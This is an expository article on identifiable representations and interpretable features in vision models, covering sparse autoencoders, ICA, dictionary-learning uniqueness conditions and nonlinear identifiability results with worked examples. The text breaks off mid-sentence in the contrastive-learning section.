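# Identifiable representations and interpretable features in vision models

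## What is an identifiable representation?

A vision model turns an image into a list of numbers, called its representation of the image, and uses those numbers for tasks such as naming the object or picking a matching caption. Two copies of the same model, trained on the same photographs from different random starting points, will usually compute different lists for the same image, even if they do their task equally well. A representation is identifiable if all solutions that fit the data equally well agree up to some stated change, such as reordering the numbers.

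Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, take the term from classical statistics, where a model is identifiable if enough data would determine its parameters completely. Neural networks don't meet this definition, since anyone can reorder the neurons in a layer without changing the network's output. The theory therefore concerns whether a network's representations are identifiable. This matters to anyone who wants to claim that the 212th number in a representation tracks stripes in more than one training run.

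### Units, features and polysemanticity

Image encoders are the models that compute such lists. A supervised network such as ResNet-50 learns from labeled photographs, most often with the thousand categories of ImageNet. CLIP, from OpenAI, learns to match images with their captions. DINOv2, from Meta, learns from images alone. Recent encoders are mostly vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and compute one vector per patch.

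One coordinate of such a vector is a unit, or neuron. Some units are monosemantic, meaning they respond to one concept, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) shows a unit with high activations for both donuts and carrots, and *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020) includes one that responds to dining rooms, fire escapes and other things. The distinction isn't sharp, because a unit active for airplanes and airports responds to either two concepts or one, depending on whether "aviation" counts as a concept. A concept also doesn't need an everyday name. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats human readability as a property that some of a model's concepts have and others may lack.

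Polysemantic units are the main reason researchers look beyond single units. The field uses "feature" broadly, for any part of a representation that someone proposes as meaningful: a unit, a direction (a weighted sum of units), or a vector from a learned dictionary. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) gives a toy example in which neuron A responds to cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and neuron B responds to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. Neither neuron can be interpreted alone, but high activity in both points to a car wheel.

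Sharing of this kind is unavoidable when a network stores more features than it has units, which is called superposition. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) defines superposition as each latent factor having its own direction in the representation, with at least some of these directions not at right angles. For example, two units can represent three factors along directions 120 degrees apart. Any two of these directions have an inner product of −1/2, so reading off the first factor along its own direction gives its value minus half of each of the others. There is no interference if the other two factors are zero, as they often will be when few factors are active in any one image.

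### How a feature gets its name, and how to test it

Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) give a clear example in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the patch vectors of a CLIP vision transformer. The autoencoder is a small second network that rewrites each vector as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Here the vectors have 768 units and the dictionary has 24,576 features.

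A simple classifier used CLIP's representation of a photograph to label the bird a blue jay. Stevens and colleagues selected the patches on the bird's wing, found the dictionary feature most active there, and saw that the ImageNet images that activate it most showed blue feathers. The label "blue feathers" was still a guess based on a few images. To test it, they lowered the feature's value, rebuilt the patch vectors from the altered code, added back the autoencoder's original reconstruction error, and reran the rest of the model. The prediction changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. Suppressing a "yellow feathers" feature likewise changed a prediction from tropical kingbird to gray kingbird.

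Unlike the top images, the edit provides evidence that the classifier depends on the feature. But Stevens and colleagues found these cases by hand, through an interactive tool, and they don't report how many features such an edit fails for. The examples also leave open the question of identifiability, which here is whether a second autoencoder trained on the same vectors would contain a blue-feathers feature. It might instead split the blue of jays from the blue of parrots, or merge blue with wings, and still reconstruct the vectors just as well.

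### Factors, images and encoders

To ask it precisely, theorists suppose that a vector z of latent factors lies behind every image: the size of an object, its position, the presence of stripes. An unknown function g, the world and the camera taken together, turns the factors into an image, x = g(z). The encoder f then computes the representation f(x). Chaining the two gives

h = f∘g, that is, h(z) = f(g(z)),

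which leads directly from factors to representation. If h were known, one could read off exactly which factors each unit depends on. In practice researchers have x and f, while z and g stay hidden.

It is a little surprising that h can be simple, because both f and g are complicated. Adding two photographs pixel by pixel gives a blurry double exposure rather than a photograph of both objects, so g is certainly not linear. Klindt and colleagues added a vision transformer's representations of a dog and a cat, and found the sum close to its representation of a photograph with both animals. Over ten further examples, the similarity was well above their baseline in the representation (p < 10⁻⁵) but not in the pixels (p ≈ 0.88). This is roughly what one would expect if h were linear, although ten examples is a small sample and the match was only approximate.

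The set-up assumes that images come from a definite list of factors. Klindt and colleagues concede that this assumption is controversial, but they argue that the same theory applies if g is instead a function that extracts features from images.

### What "up to" allows

*Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus et al., 2026) gives the standard definition, in which an encoder f identifies the latent factors up to a class of transformations if h = f∘g belongs to that class, where g maps the factors to the data. A training method has identifiable representations if every optimal encoder meets this condition. A smaller class means stronger recovery of the factors.

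| Ambiguity that remains | Form of h | What a single unit depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary non-linear | any invertible function | possibly all factors, in any tangle |
| Linear | h(z) = Az, with A invertible | a weighted sum of factors |
| Rotation | h(z) = Rz, with R a rotation | a weighted sum of factors, with distances between images in factor space preserved |
| Permutation with scale | h(z) = DPz, with P a reordering and D a rescaling of each coordinate | one factor |

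A representation in the first row may contain all the information about the factors and still be no easier to read than the pixels. In the last row, each unit is one factor, though the factors may be in a different order and measured on different scales. A stricter requirement would be pointless, because factors have no natural order and often no natural sign. Nelson and colleagues remark, for example, that there is no fixed rule for whether an object's horizontal position should run from left to right or from right to left. Joshi and colleagues also consider a case similar to the last row, in which each unit is a smooth invertible function of one factor, so it still tracks only that factor but on a nonlinear scale.

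The step from rotation to permutation may look small. It isn't, as two factors are enough to show. Let z₁ be an object's size and z₂ the strength of its stripes, independent of each other, each with mean 0 and variance 1. One encoder outputs the factors themselves. Another outputs them after a rotation by 45 degrees:

u₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2.

An object two standard deviations larger than average, with stripes of average strength, gives u₂ = 1.41. So does an object of average size with stripes two standard deviations stronger than average. You therefore can't tell from u₂ alone which of the two is in the picture.

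Suppose the task needs the score 3z₁ + z₂. With the first encoder, the readout weights are 3 and 1. With the second, they are √2 and 2√2, since √2·u₁ + 2√2·u₂ = (z₁ − z₂) + 2(z₁ + z₂) = 3z₁ + z₂. The scores are equal for every image, so the task loss is equal too, and more data would not distinguish the encoders. The usual penalty on large weights would not either, because the squared weights add up to 10 in both cases. In general, a freely chosen linear readout can compensate for any invertible linear map of the representation, including a rotation, and leave the task loss unchanged. A flexible non-linear network may be able to compensate for many more transformations.

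This is why linear recovery, though useful, leaves single units hard to interpret. Zhou and Klindt (2026) point out in *Complete or Sparse* that after an arbitrary linear map, a unit will almost certainly be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to a combination of factors. Units can mix factors even without superposition, where they are forced to share because there isn't room for every factor. The example has two units for two factors, and the directions of size and stripes remain at right angles after the rotation.

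### The right answer and the same answer

So far the standard has been recovery of the true factors, but much of the experimental literature instead measures whether two training runs agree. Nelson and colleagues call agreement between runs statistical identifiability and recovery of the true factors structural identifiability.

If two runs both recover the true factors up to some class of maps, such as invertible linear maps, they also agree with each other up to that class. Suppose that h₁(z) = A₁z and h₂(z) = A₂z, where A₁ and A₂ are invertible. Then h₂(z) = A₂A₁⁻¹h₁(z), and A₂A₁⁻¹ is also an invertible linear map. The same argument works for rotations, and for permutations with scaling, because inverting one such map and then applying another gives a map of the same kind. The result also holds approximately when there are small errors. If each run, once aligned, is within ε of the true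 factors, the aligned runs are within 2ε of each other, though one must still bound how much the allowed maps can stretch that error.

Runs can agree with each other without recovering the underlying factors. A training method might always arrive at u₁ and u₂ because of its penalty or starting point. Every run would then match every other exactly, unit by unit, even though each unit mixes size with stripes. Runs can also agree on everything they contain and still miss a factor, as they would if the labels never depended on stripes and every run discarded them.

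Even agreement between trained networks is only partial. Nelson and colleagues aligned the representations of two ResNet-18 networks trained independently on the same data, and measured the remaining error as a fraction of the diameter of the representation space. The error was 0.382 with the best reordering of units, 0.206 with the best rigid transformation (essentially a rotation), and 0.175 with the best linear map. Much of the apparent disagreement therefore came from the networks spreading similar information differently over their units, but a good part of the error remained even after the best linear map.

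The true factors behind real photographs are unknown, so researchers can directly check only whether runs agree. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore treat agreement as a prerequisite, because where runs disagree, recovery of any ground truth must also be poor. Testing recovery itself requires data whose factors the experimenter has set. Even then, there can be more than one reasonable choice of factors. Joshi and colleagues give the example of an electrical circuit, where voltage equals current times resistance. An encoder that lists all three quantities and an encoder that omits one may carry the same information, so researchers cannot determine from the representation alone which description is right.

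### The mean correlation coefficient

The usual score for recovery up to permutation and scale is the mean correlation coefficient, or MCC, which *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) traces to work by Hyvärinen and Morioka in 2016. One computes the correlation of every true factor with every recovered feature, pairs factors and features one to one so that the total is as large as possible, and averages the absolute correlations of the pairs. For d factors, with π running over all possible pairings, *Identifying Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations from Multi-Node Interventions* (2023) writes this as

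MCC = max over π of (1/d) Σⱼ |corr(zⱼ, ẑ_π(j))|,

where ẑ stands for the recovered features. Say that size correlates 0.10 with feature A and 0.95 with feature B, while stripes correlate −0.85 with A and 0.20 with B. Pairing size with A and stripes with B gives an average of 0.15. The opposite pairing gives (0.95 + 0.85)/2 = 0.90, and that is the MCC. The absolute value forgives the reversed sign, and correlation ignores scale. When the true factors are unknown, researchers compute the same score between two training runs, and it then measures agreement.

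For the rotated encoder, every correlation between a unit and a factor is 0.71 in absolute value, so the MCC is 0.71 however units and factors are paired. No rotation of two such factors can score lower, so 0.7 is not necessarily a good result. With four factors spread evenly over four units, the MCC would be 0.5. In the two-factor example, a linear regression from u₁ and u₂ still recovers the factors perfectly, with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 1. R² measures linear recovery, while MCC measures how well single units match single factors, and papers such as Zhou and Klindt's report a score for each.

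MCC can also be misleading. If large objects are nearly always striped, a unit that mixes size and stripes correlates strongly with both. Joshi and colleagues obtained scores of up to 0.97 for mixed encoders when the factors were highly correlated. Because the score covers only matched pairs, an encoder that captures just one factor out of ten gets a perfect score if it captures that factor well. With few images per unit, some feature will also match each factor by chance. Joshi and colleagues put the threshold for concern at about one unit per ten images, which a test with 64 units and 500 labelled images exceeds. At one unit per two images, random noise reached an MCC of 0.83 in their experiments, and they advise reporting a random encoder's score alongside the real one's.

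## When can sparse factors be recovered from a linear mixture?

If a representation is linear in the latent factors z, it has the form y = Az, where the unknown matrix A may mix the factors, as the 45-degree rotation mixed size and stripes. Recovering the factors without knowing A requires an assumption about them. We could assume that they vary independently, or that only a few are active in any one image.

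### Independent component analysis

Linear independent component analysis (ICA) assumes that there are as many units as factors, that A is invertible, and that the factors are statistically independent. Pierre Comon proved in 1994 that the factors are then identifiable up to order, sign and scale, provided that at most one of them is Gaussian (its values follow a bell curve).

Most ICA algorithms begin with whitening, a linear step that gives every unit mean 0 and variance 1 and removes all correlations between units. If the factors are put on the same scale, the whitened units differ from them only by a rotation, perhaps with a reflection. Correlations can't reveal the angle of this rotation, because rotating size and stripes by any angle gives units that are still uncorrelated.

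If the two factors are independent standard Gaussians, the rotation angle cannot be recovered from the data. Their joint density is proportional to exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin. A rotation preserves that distance, so the rotated units are also independent Gaussians with the same distribution, and every angle would fit even unlimited data equally well.

Other distributions do single out an angle. One measure of departure from the bell curve is excess kurtosis, which for a variable with mean 0 and variance 1 is the average of its fourth power minus 3. It is zero for a Gaussian. For the mixture u = cos(α)·z₁ + sin(α)·z₂ of independent factors with excess kurtosis κ₁ and κ₂, it equals

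cos⁴(α)·κ₁ + sin⁴(α)·κ₂.

If κ₁ and κ₂ are both 3, a unit that carries one factor scores 3 and the 45-degree mixture scores only 1.5, so a search for the highest score finds the factors. If z₂ is Gaussian, the score is highest at z₁, and z₂ is then determined because it is at right angles to z₁. The search therefore still works with one Gaussian factor, but not with two.

Sparse factors suit ICA well because a variable that is usually zero is far from Gaussian. A factor that is zero in 90% of images and Gaussian in the rest has an excess kurtosis of 27.

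Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, compared ICA with publicly released sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the activations of three small language models. ICA was competitive at predicting a text's class from a handful of features. It was better than the SAEs at disrupting one class when a small or medium number of features were switched off, but the SAEs matched and sometimes beat it when the number was larger. Liu and Han warn against reading much into the disruption test alone. On a million GPT-2 activations, the standard ICA procedure met its stopping rule in only 2 of 12 layers, and in 10 after they normalized the length of each vector and relaxed the rule. All of these experiments used language models, so they are not evidence about vision.

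### More factors than units

ICA returns at most as many components as there are units. This is too few under superposition, where there are more factors than units. A then has n rows, one per unit, and m > n columns, one per factor. Each column, called an atom, is the direction along which the representation encodes one factor. Infinitely many codes z now give the same y, so we need sparsity to choose among them. A code is k-sparse if at most k of its entries are non-zero, and the positions of those entries are its support.

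Suppose first that A is known. Whether sparsity is enough then depends on the spark of A, the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent. If the spark is greater than 2k, no two different k-sparse codes give the same representation. To see why, let Az = Az′ for two k-sparse codes, so that A(z − z′) = 0. The difference z − z′ has at most 2k non-zero entries. If it had any, the corresponding columns of A would be linearly dependent, which is impossible for 2k or fewer columns when the spark is greater than 2k. Hence z = z′.

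The condition is also necessary. If some 2k or fewer columns are linearly dependent, moving half of the terms in their dependence equation to the other side gives two different k-sparse codes for the same vector.

Any n + 1 vectors in n dimensions are dependent, so the spark is at most n + 1 and k can be at most n/2. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) shows that almost every matrix reaches this limit. For a dictionary the size of the one Stevens and colleagues used (768 units and 24,576 atoms), up to 384 factors could be active at once. However, deciding whether a given matrix meets the spark condition is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for large matrices. Two very different codes may also have almost the same representation, and a little noise would then make it hard to tell which code produced it.

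Mutual coherence is much easier to compute. For atoms of length 1, it is the largest absolute inner product between two different atoms:

μ = max over i ≠ j of |⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩|.

The coherence μ gives a lower bound on the spark. Take p dependent atoms, and scale the dependence so that its largest coefficient in magnitude is 1 and belongs to a₁. Then a₁ equals minus the sum of the other terms. Taking the inner product of both sides with a₁ gives 1 ≤ (p − 1)μ, so p ≥ 1 + 1/μ. Every k-sparse code is therefore unique if k < (1 + 1/μ)/2. This test is convenient but very cautious. Lloyd Welch's bound implies that any 24,576 unit vectors in 768 dimensions have a coherence of at least 0.0355, so the test can never certify more than 14 active factors for a dictionary of that size.

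The restricted isometry property, which Emmanuel Candès and Terence Tao named, deals with noise. The constant δₛ is the smallest number for which

(1 − δₛ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Az‖² ≤ (1 + δₛ)‖z‖² for every s-sparse z,

where ‖z‖ is the length of z. If δ₂ₖ is below 1, the difference between two distinct k-sparse codes can't map to zero, so the codes are unique. If both codes also reproduce the same noisy vector to within η, they differ by at most 2η/√(1 − δ₂ₖ). Uniqueness results for sparse autoencoders use an approximate form of the property.

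Computing δ₂ₖ exactly is again impractical for large matrices, but random matrices have a small δ₂ₖ with high probability when n ≥ C·k·log(m/k), for some constant C. This is the central bound of compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, and Klindt and colleagues apply it to neural representations. If C is 1 and the logarithm is natural, 768 units would allow about 150 active factors out of 24,576. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, and the bound may not apply to trained networks because their directions are not random.

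### Three atoms in a plane

The earlier example of three directions at 120 degrees shows these conditions at work. Let

a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), a₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2).

No two of these are parallel, but a₁ + a₂ + a₃ = 0, so the spark is 3. Since 3 > 2·1, every 1-sparse code is unique. The coherence μ is 1/2, so the lower bound 1 + 1/μ equals the spark in this case.

Codes with two active factors cannot always be recovered, because 3 is not greater than 4. The code (1, 1, 0) gives a₁ + a₂, and the code (0, 0, −1) gives −a₃, which is the same vector. If the image contains the first two factors, a search for the sparsest code will instead return the third factor with a negative sign.

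Codes with at most two active factors are unique again if no entry can be negative. A sends only the multiples of (1, 1, 1) to zero, so two codes for the same point must differ by the same amount t in every entry, and their smallest entries must also differ by t. Both smallest entries are 0, because each code has at most two active factors and no negative entries, so t = 0 and the codes are equal. Codes with three active factors would not be unique even with this constraint, since (1, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0) both give the origin.

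Non-negativity is a natural assumption for the presence of stripes, since an image can't have a negative amount of them. It is less natural for horizontal position. The standard sparse autoencoder imposes non-negativity on every feature, because its encoder ends by setting negative values to zero.

### When the dictionary is unknown

For a trained vision model nobody knows A, so both the dictionary and the codes have to come from the data. Order and scale are then lost for good. For any reordering P and any rescaling D of the entries,

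Az = (AD⁻¹P⁻¹)(PDz),

and the new codes PDz are exactly as sparse as the old ones. Some limit on the number of atoms is also necessary, as Garfinkle and Hillar point out, since a dictionary with one atom per image would fit any dataset with 1-sparse codes.

The simplest case has as many atoms as units. Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012), in *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*, assume an invertible n × n dictionary A, no noise, and random codes in which each factor is active with a small probability θ, independently of the others. They write the images as the columns of a matrix Y = AX, where each row of X lists one factor's values over all images. The rows of Y and X span the same space, and the rows of X are the sparsest vectors in it, because a mixture of two factors is usually active whenever either of them is. If θ is 0.1, a single factor is zero in 90% of images, while a mixture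 of two is zero in about 81%.

From this they prove that, with high probability, a number of images proportional to n log n is enough to determine A and X up to order and scale. They exclude alternatives in which no factor is active more often than the most frequently active true factor. For very sparse codes, no method could succeed if the number of images grew more slowly than n log n, because some atoms would probably never appear in the data.

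*When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) gives the main uniqueness theorems for dictionaries with more atoms than units. The theorems require the spark of A to exceed 2k, which makes k-sparse codes unique. The learned dictionary only has to have m atoms and reproduce the data with k-sparse codes, with no condition on its spark.

Their argument is easiest to see for k = 1. Every image then lies on one of m lines through the origin, one line per atom, and a second dictionary of m atoms must have one atom on each line to cover them all. For larger k, images with the same support lie in a k-dimensional subspace. With enough images per support, the second dictionary must have the same subspaces, and their intersections give smaller subspaces and eventually the lines. For example, with three independent atoms in three dimensions and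 k = 2, the data fill three planes, and each pair of planes meets along one atom.

The recovery guarantees assume a lot of data. If the active entries are random, k + 1 images from each possible support (set of k active factors) are enough with probability one. For 100 factors with 3 active at a time, there are 161,700 supports, so 646,800 images are enough. Hillar and Sommer also construct a fixed set of codes that works for every suitable dictionary, but in this example it would need about 78 billion images. With 24,576 factors and 10 active, the number of supports alone exceeds 10³⁷. These numbers are sufficient but not necessary, and Hillar and Sommer note that experiments at moderate compression have succeeded with much less data.

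Garfinkle and Hillar show that most supports can be missing, provided that every factor appears in the same number of supports, the supports containing a given factor share only that factor, and each support comes with enough varied images. For example, if 100 factors are arranged in a 10 × 10 grid and each row and each column is a support, these 20 supports suffice because a row and a column share exactly one factor. This reduces the number of different combinations needed more than the number of images. In the example with 3 active factors, 100 well-chosen supports replace the 161,700, but the theorem requires 323,401 images of each.

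The requirement on supports also has a practical meaning. Say that stripes and grass only ever appear together, with strengths z₁ and z₂ and atoms a₁ and a₂. Then

z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ = z₁(a₁ + a₂) + (z₂ − z₁)a₂,

so a dictionary with a merged "stripes plus grass" atom fits as well as the true one and uses no more active entries. Only images with one and not the other can separate them.

Garfinkle and Hillar also allow for noise and for a wrong guess about the number of factors. As long as the noise is small, the error in the recovered atoms grows at most in proportion to it. If the learned dictionary is too large, some true atoms may be lost. In the grid example, the number of true atoms guaranteed to be recovered falls by one for each surplus atom, so a dictionary of 110 atoms for 100 factors is sure to contain at least 90 of the true atoms.

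Even a correctly recovered dictionary may look meaningless until its sparse codes are compared with the original data. Hillar and Sommer describe an experiment that used a random matrix to compress 16 × 16 patches of natural images to half their size before dictionary learning. The resulting atoms looked like noise, but correlating the sparse codes with the original patches revealed the edge-like patterns that dictionary learning finds on uncompressed patches.

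### Finding the unique solution

Even a unique solution can be impractical to compute. With a known dictionary, one could try every support, but the number of supports quickly becomes too large as the dictionary grows. Balas Natarajan proved in 1995 that finding the sparsest code is NP-hard in general. Practical methods therefore use a faster search and rely on conditions under which it gives the same answer as the exact one.

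L1 minimisation replaces the number of non-zero entries with the sum of their absolute values, ‖z‖₁. Minimising this sum subject to Az = y is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently. In the plane example, let y = a₁. Every code for y has the form (1 + t, t, t), and |1 + t| + 2|t| is smallest at t = 0, which gives the correct code (1, 0, 0). Minimising the sum of squares would instead give (2/3, −1/3, −1/3), with all three factors active. Candès proved in 2008 that L1 minimisation recovers every k-sparse code exactly if δ₂ₖ is below √2 − 1, or about 0.41. This condition is not necessary, since the plane example has δ₂ = 0.5 and the method still finds all its 1-sparse codes. For noisy data, the quantity to minimise is ‖y − Az‖² + λ‖z‖₁. A larger λ gives sparser codes but also shrinks the entries that remain, so the 1 in the example becomes 1 − λ/2. With a fixed dictionary,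 the L1 problem is convex, so every local minimum is global. Klindt and colleagues describe this step as non-convex and NP-hard, which is true of minimising the number of non-zero entries but not of the L1 problem.

Orthogonal matching pursuit builds the support one atom at a time. At each step, it picks the atom with the largest absolute inner product with the residual, which starts as y. It then refits y by least squares on all the chosen atoms and subtracts the fit from y to get the new residual. It stops when it has k atoms or the residual is small. Plain matching pursuit skips the joint refit. Neither method removes an atom once it is chosen, so an early mistake stays in the support. For y = a₁ + a₂ in the plane, the first choice is a₃ with coefficient −1, which fits perfectly but is wrong if the factors can't be negative. A version that considers only positive inner products picks a₁,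 then a₂, and the refit gives (1, 1, 0). Joel Tropp proved in 2004 that orthogonal matching pursuit recovers every k-sparse code if k < (1 + 1/μ)/2, the same coherence condition that guarantees uniqueness.

Learning the dictionary along with the codes is harder, because the product of two unknowns makes the problem non-convex even with an L1 penalty. The common approach alternates between finding codes for the current dictionary and improving the dictionary for the current codes, and it can stop at a poor local minimum. For square dictionaries, Spielman and colleagues avoid this by using L1 minimisation to look for sparse vectors in the row space of Y, one linear program at a time. Their proof requires on the order of n² log² n images, far more than the n log n that make the solution unique, and allows only about √n active factors per image. For 768 units, ignoring constants, that is about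 26 million images rather than 5,000, with about 28 active factors in each. They also prove that methods of this kind fail once the number of active factors goes much beyond √n. For larger dictionaries, Hillar and Sommer leave open when a learning algorithm will converge, so two training runs may end with different dictionaries even on data that have only one correct answer.

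## What makes a non-linear representation recoverable?

The recovery theorems for sparse factors assume a representation that is already linear in the factors. An encoder that starts from the image has to undo the non-linear function g, and assuming that the factors are independent is far too weak to guarantee that it recovers them. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen proved in 1999 that if g can be any smooth invertible function, infinitely many encoders turn the same data into statistically independent units, and most of them mix the factors. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) still starts from this result.

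### Independent units that mix the factors

One way to build such an encoder is to rotate by an angle that varies from place to place. Let size z₁ and stripes z₂ be independent standard Gaussians, and let r = √(z₁² + z₂²) be the distance from the origin. Now turn every point about the origin by the angle α(r) = 22.5° · r²:

u₁ = z₁ cos α(r) − z₂ sin α(r) and u₂ = z₁ sin α(r) + z₂ cos α(r).

This swirl rotates each circle centered on the origin rigidly and preserves area. It therefore leaves the pair's Gaussian distribution unchanged, as a plain rotation would, so u₁ and u₂ are independent.

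They are also badly mixed. For an object with average stripes, a size one standard deviation above average gives (0.92, 0.38), and two standard deviations above gives (0, 2). As the object grows, the first unit rises and then falls back to zero, while the second keeps rising. A linear regression on both units, which was perfect after the 45-degree rotation, now recovers only 38% of each factor's variance.

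Assuming non-Gaussian factors, which makes linear ICA identifiable, doesn't help here, because we can reshape each continuous factor into a Gaussian with a function of that factor alone, apply the swirl, and then reverse the reshaping. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf, 2022) also describes a local version for factors distributed uniformly over a cube. It rotates the points inside a small ball by an angle that falls to zero at the ball's edge, and leaves the rest of the cube unchanged. We can chain any number of these swirls.

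A second construction, due to Georges Darmois, uses only the observed variables. With two, x₁ and x₂, the first unit is the percentile of x₁, and the second is the percentile of x₂ among cases with the same x₁. This makes the units uniform and independent. As *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) points out, it works even if the true factors are not independent. Independent units are therefore no evidence that an encoder has found the factors.

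### Disentanglement without labels

Machine learning researchers encountered the same problem in work on disentanglement, the attempt to give each factor its own unit. Their main tool in the late 2010s was the variational autoencoder (VAE), an encoder and decoder trained jointly, with a penalty that pushes the codes towards a fixed distribution, usually independent Gaussians.

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) extended the impossibility result to this setting. It proved that for any two or more independent factors with a density, infinitely many invertible maps leave the factors' distribution unchanged but make every output depend on every factor almost everywhere. So every disentangled model has a counterpart that produces the same images equally often, but in which changing size alone changes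 every unit. The theorem covers arbitrary generators. Real images may have more structure, but a method can use it only if its inductive biases match that structure.

They also trained more than 12,000 models, using six VAE methods on seven data sets of simple images with known factors. The choice of method explained on average 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. No score computed without labels reliably picked out the good runs. Settings chosen on one metric and data set did at least as well as a random choice in 80.7% of trials when only the seed changed, but in 54.9% when the metric and data set changed too. These methods are now old, but the theorem applies to any method that uses only the images and the assumption that the factors are independent.

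### Auxiliary variables

When only the images are observed, a false solution has to preserve just one distribution of the factors. If each image also comes with an observed variable u that changes this distribution, such as a time index, a domain or a class label, a false solution has to fit the distributions for all values of u at once. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) states that methods using such a variable all assume the factors are independent given u. The factors' distributions must also vary enough with u.

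Time-contrastive learning, which Hyvärinen and Morioka introduced in 2016, cuts a time series into segments and trains a network to tell which segment each observation came from. As an example, let size and stripes be Gaussian with mean 0 in every segment. Both have variance 1 in segment A, size has variance 4 in segment B, and stripes have variance 4 in segment C. A perfect classifier then computes

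log [p(x|B)/p(x|A)] = (3/8)z₁² − log 2 and log [p(x|C)/p(x|A)] = (3/8)z₂² − log 2.

The non-linear generator g also changes the density of the images, but by the same factor in every segment, so the factor cancels in the ratios. This is why the method works even though g is unknown.

In general, the classifier can put any weights on the network's last layer, so that layer contains the squares z₁² and z₂² only up to a linear map. Linear ICA can separate them if the variances fluctuate independently across segments. Even then, each unit shows how far a factor is from its average but not in which direction, so a unit that encodes size responds similarly to very large and very small objects.

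The factors' variances must also change separately across segments. If both variances were 4 in segment B and 9 in segment C, the classifier would depend only on z₁² + z₂², which is r². The swirl doesn't change r², so the swirled encoder would classify the segments just as well.

In the identifiable VAE, which Ilyes Khemakhem and colleagues proposed in 2020, the distribution of the codes depends on u. The model assumes that u controls k statistics of each factor. For a Gaussian whose mean and variance both vary, k is 2 and the statistics are z and z². With d factors, dk + 1 sufficiently different values of u are enough to recover these statistics up to a linear map, so 21 values are enough for ten such Gaussians. If k is at least 2 and g meets some smoothness conditions, the linear map can't mix different factors. The method then recovers the factors up to their order and a separate invertible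 function of each.

### Sparse change over time

In video, the previous frame can serve as u. SlowVAE, a 2021 method by David Klindt and others, assumes that between nearby frames most factors barely change and a few change a lot. It models the change in the factors, Δ, with a Laplace distribution, whose density is proportional to exp(−λ(|Δ₁| + … + |Δ_d|)).

The same preference for sparsity separates atoms in dictionary learning, but here it applies to changes rather than values. If an object's size grows by 1 and its stripes stay the same, the absolute changes add up to 1. If the representation is rotated by 45 degrees, both units change by 0.71, and the sum is 1.41. The rotated changes no longer fit the assumed distribution. They would still fit a Gaussian, because the squared changes add up to 1 in both cases.

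In two dimensions, the changes whose absolute values sum to 1 form a square with its corners on the axes. A linear map that sends this square onto itself can only swap the axes or reverse them. The swirl is also ruled out, because it alters the distances between points and therefore the probabilities of the changes. The representation can then be recovered except for the order, sign and scale of its axes.

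### Sparse dependence

Still photographs have no previous frame, so another approach is to restrict the generator. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* claims recovery without auxiliary variables if each factor affects only some of the pixels. Specifically, every factor needs a set of pixels that have only that factor in common. For example, if one pixel depends on size and stripes and another on stripes and background, stripes are the only factor they share. Garfinkle and Hillar's condition on supports uses a similar intersection.

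The learned model must then explain the images with as few dependences between pixels and units as possible. A unit that mixes size with stripes generally affects every pixel that either factor affects, which adds dependences. This constraint therefore recovers the factors up to their order and an invertible function of each one.

The condition is hard to meet in photographs. It requires each factor to be the only one that some set of pixels has in common, but overall brightness affects every pixel, so the condition fails for all the other factors.

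Sébastien Lachapelle and colleagues (2022) apply sparsity to the mechanisms that change the factors, instead of to pixels. They assume that each factor depends on only a few factors at the previous time step, or that each action, such as a movement of a robot's arm, affects only a few factors. If each factor is the only common target of some set of actions, and the actions vary the factors enough, the factors can be recovered up to the same ambiguity as with sparse pixels. This approach can handle brightness, which affects every pixel, but the data must contain actions or changes over time.

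Buchholz and colleagues restrict the geometry of g instead. They prove that if g is conformal, meaning that it preserves angles locally, the factors can be recovered up to order, sign, a shift and a common scale, provided that there are more than two factors and at most one is Gaussian. Requiring g only to preserve volume is not enough, as the swirl suggests. It is unclear whether the process that produces real photographs is even approximately conformal.

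### Contrastive learning on a sphere

Contrastive learning makes its own auxiliary information by producing a second view of each image. It takes an image x, a related image x̃ (usually another crop of the same photograph, with altered colours or blur) and M unrelated images x₁⁻, …, x_M⁻. The pair (x, x̃) is the positive pair, and the unrelated images are negatives. With the encoder's outputs scaled to length 1, the InfoNCE loss is the average of

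−log [ exp(f(x)·f(x̃)/τ) / ( exp(f(x)·f(x̃)/τ) + Σᵢ exp(f(x)·f(xᵢ⁻)/τ) ) ],

where τ, the temperature, sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. This is the loss of a classifier that has to pick the related image out of M + 1 candidates. With one negative, τ = 0.5 and inner products of 0.9 for the positive and 0.1 for the negative, the classifier gives the right answer a probability of 0.83, and the loss is 0.18. SimCLR, a widely used method for training image encoders without labels, uses a loss of this kind, and CLIP adapts it to pairs of images and captions.

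Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, proved that this loss can recover factors through a non-linear generator. They assume that z lies on the unit sphere in N dimensions, with every point equally likely, and that different factors give different images. Positive pairs follow a von Mises–Fisher distribution, roughly a bell curve on a sphere:

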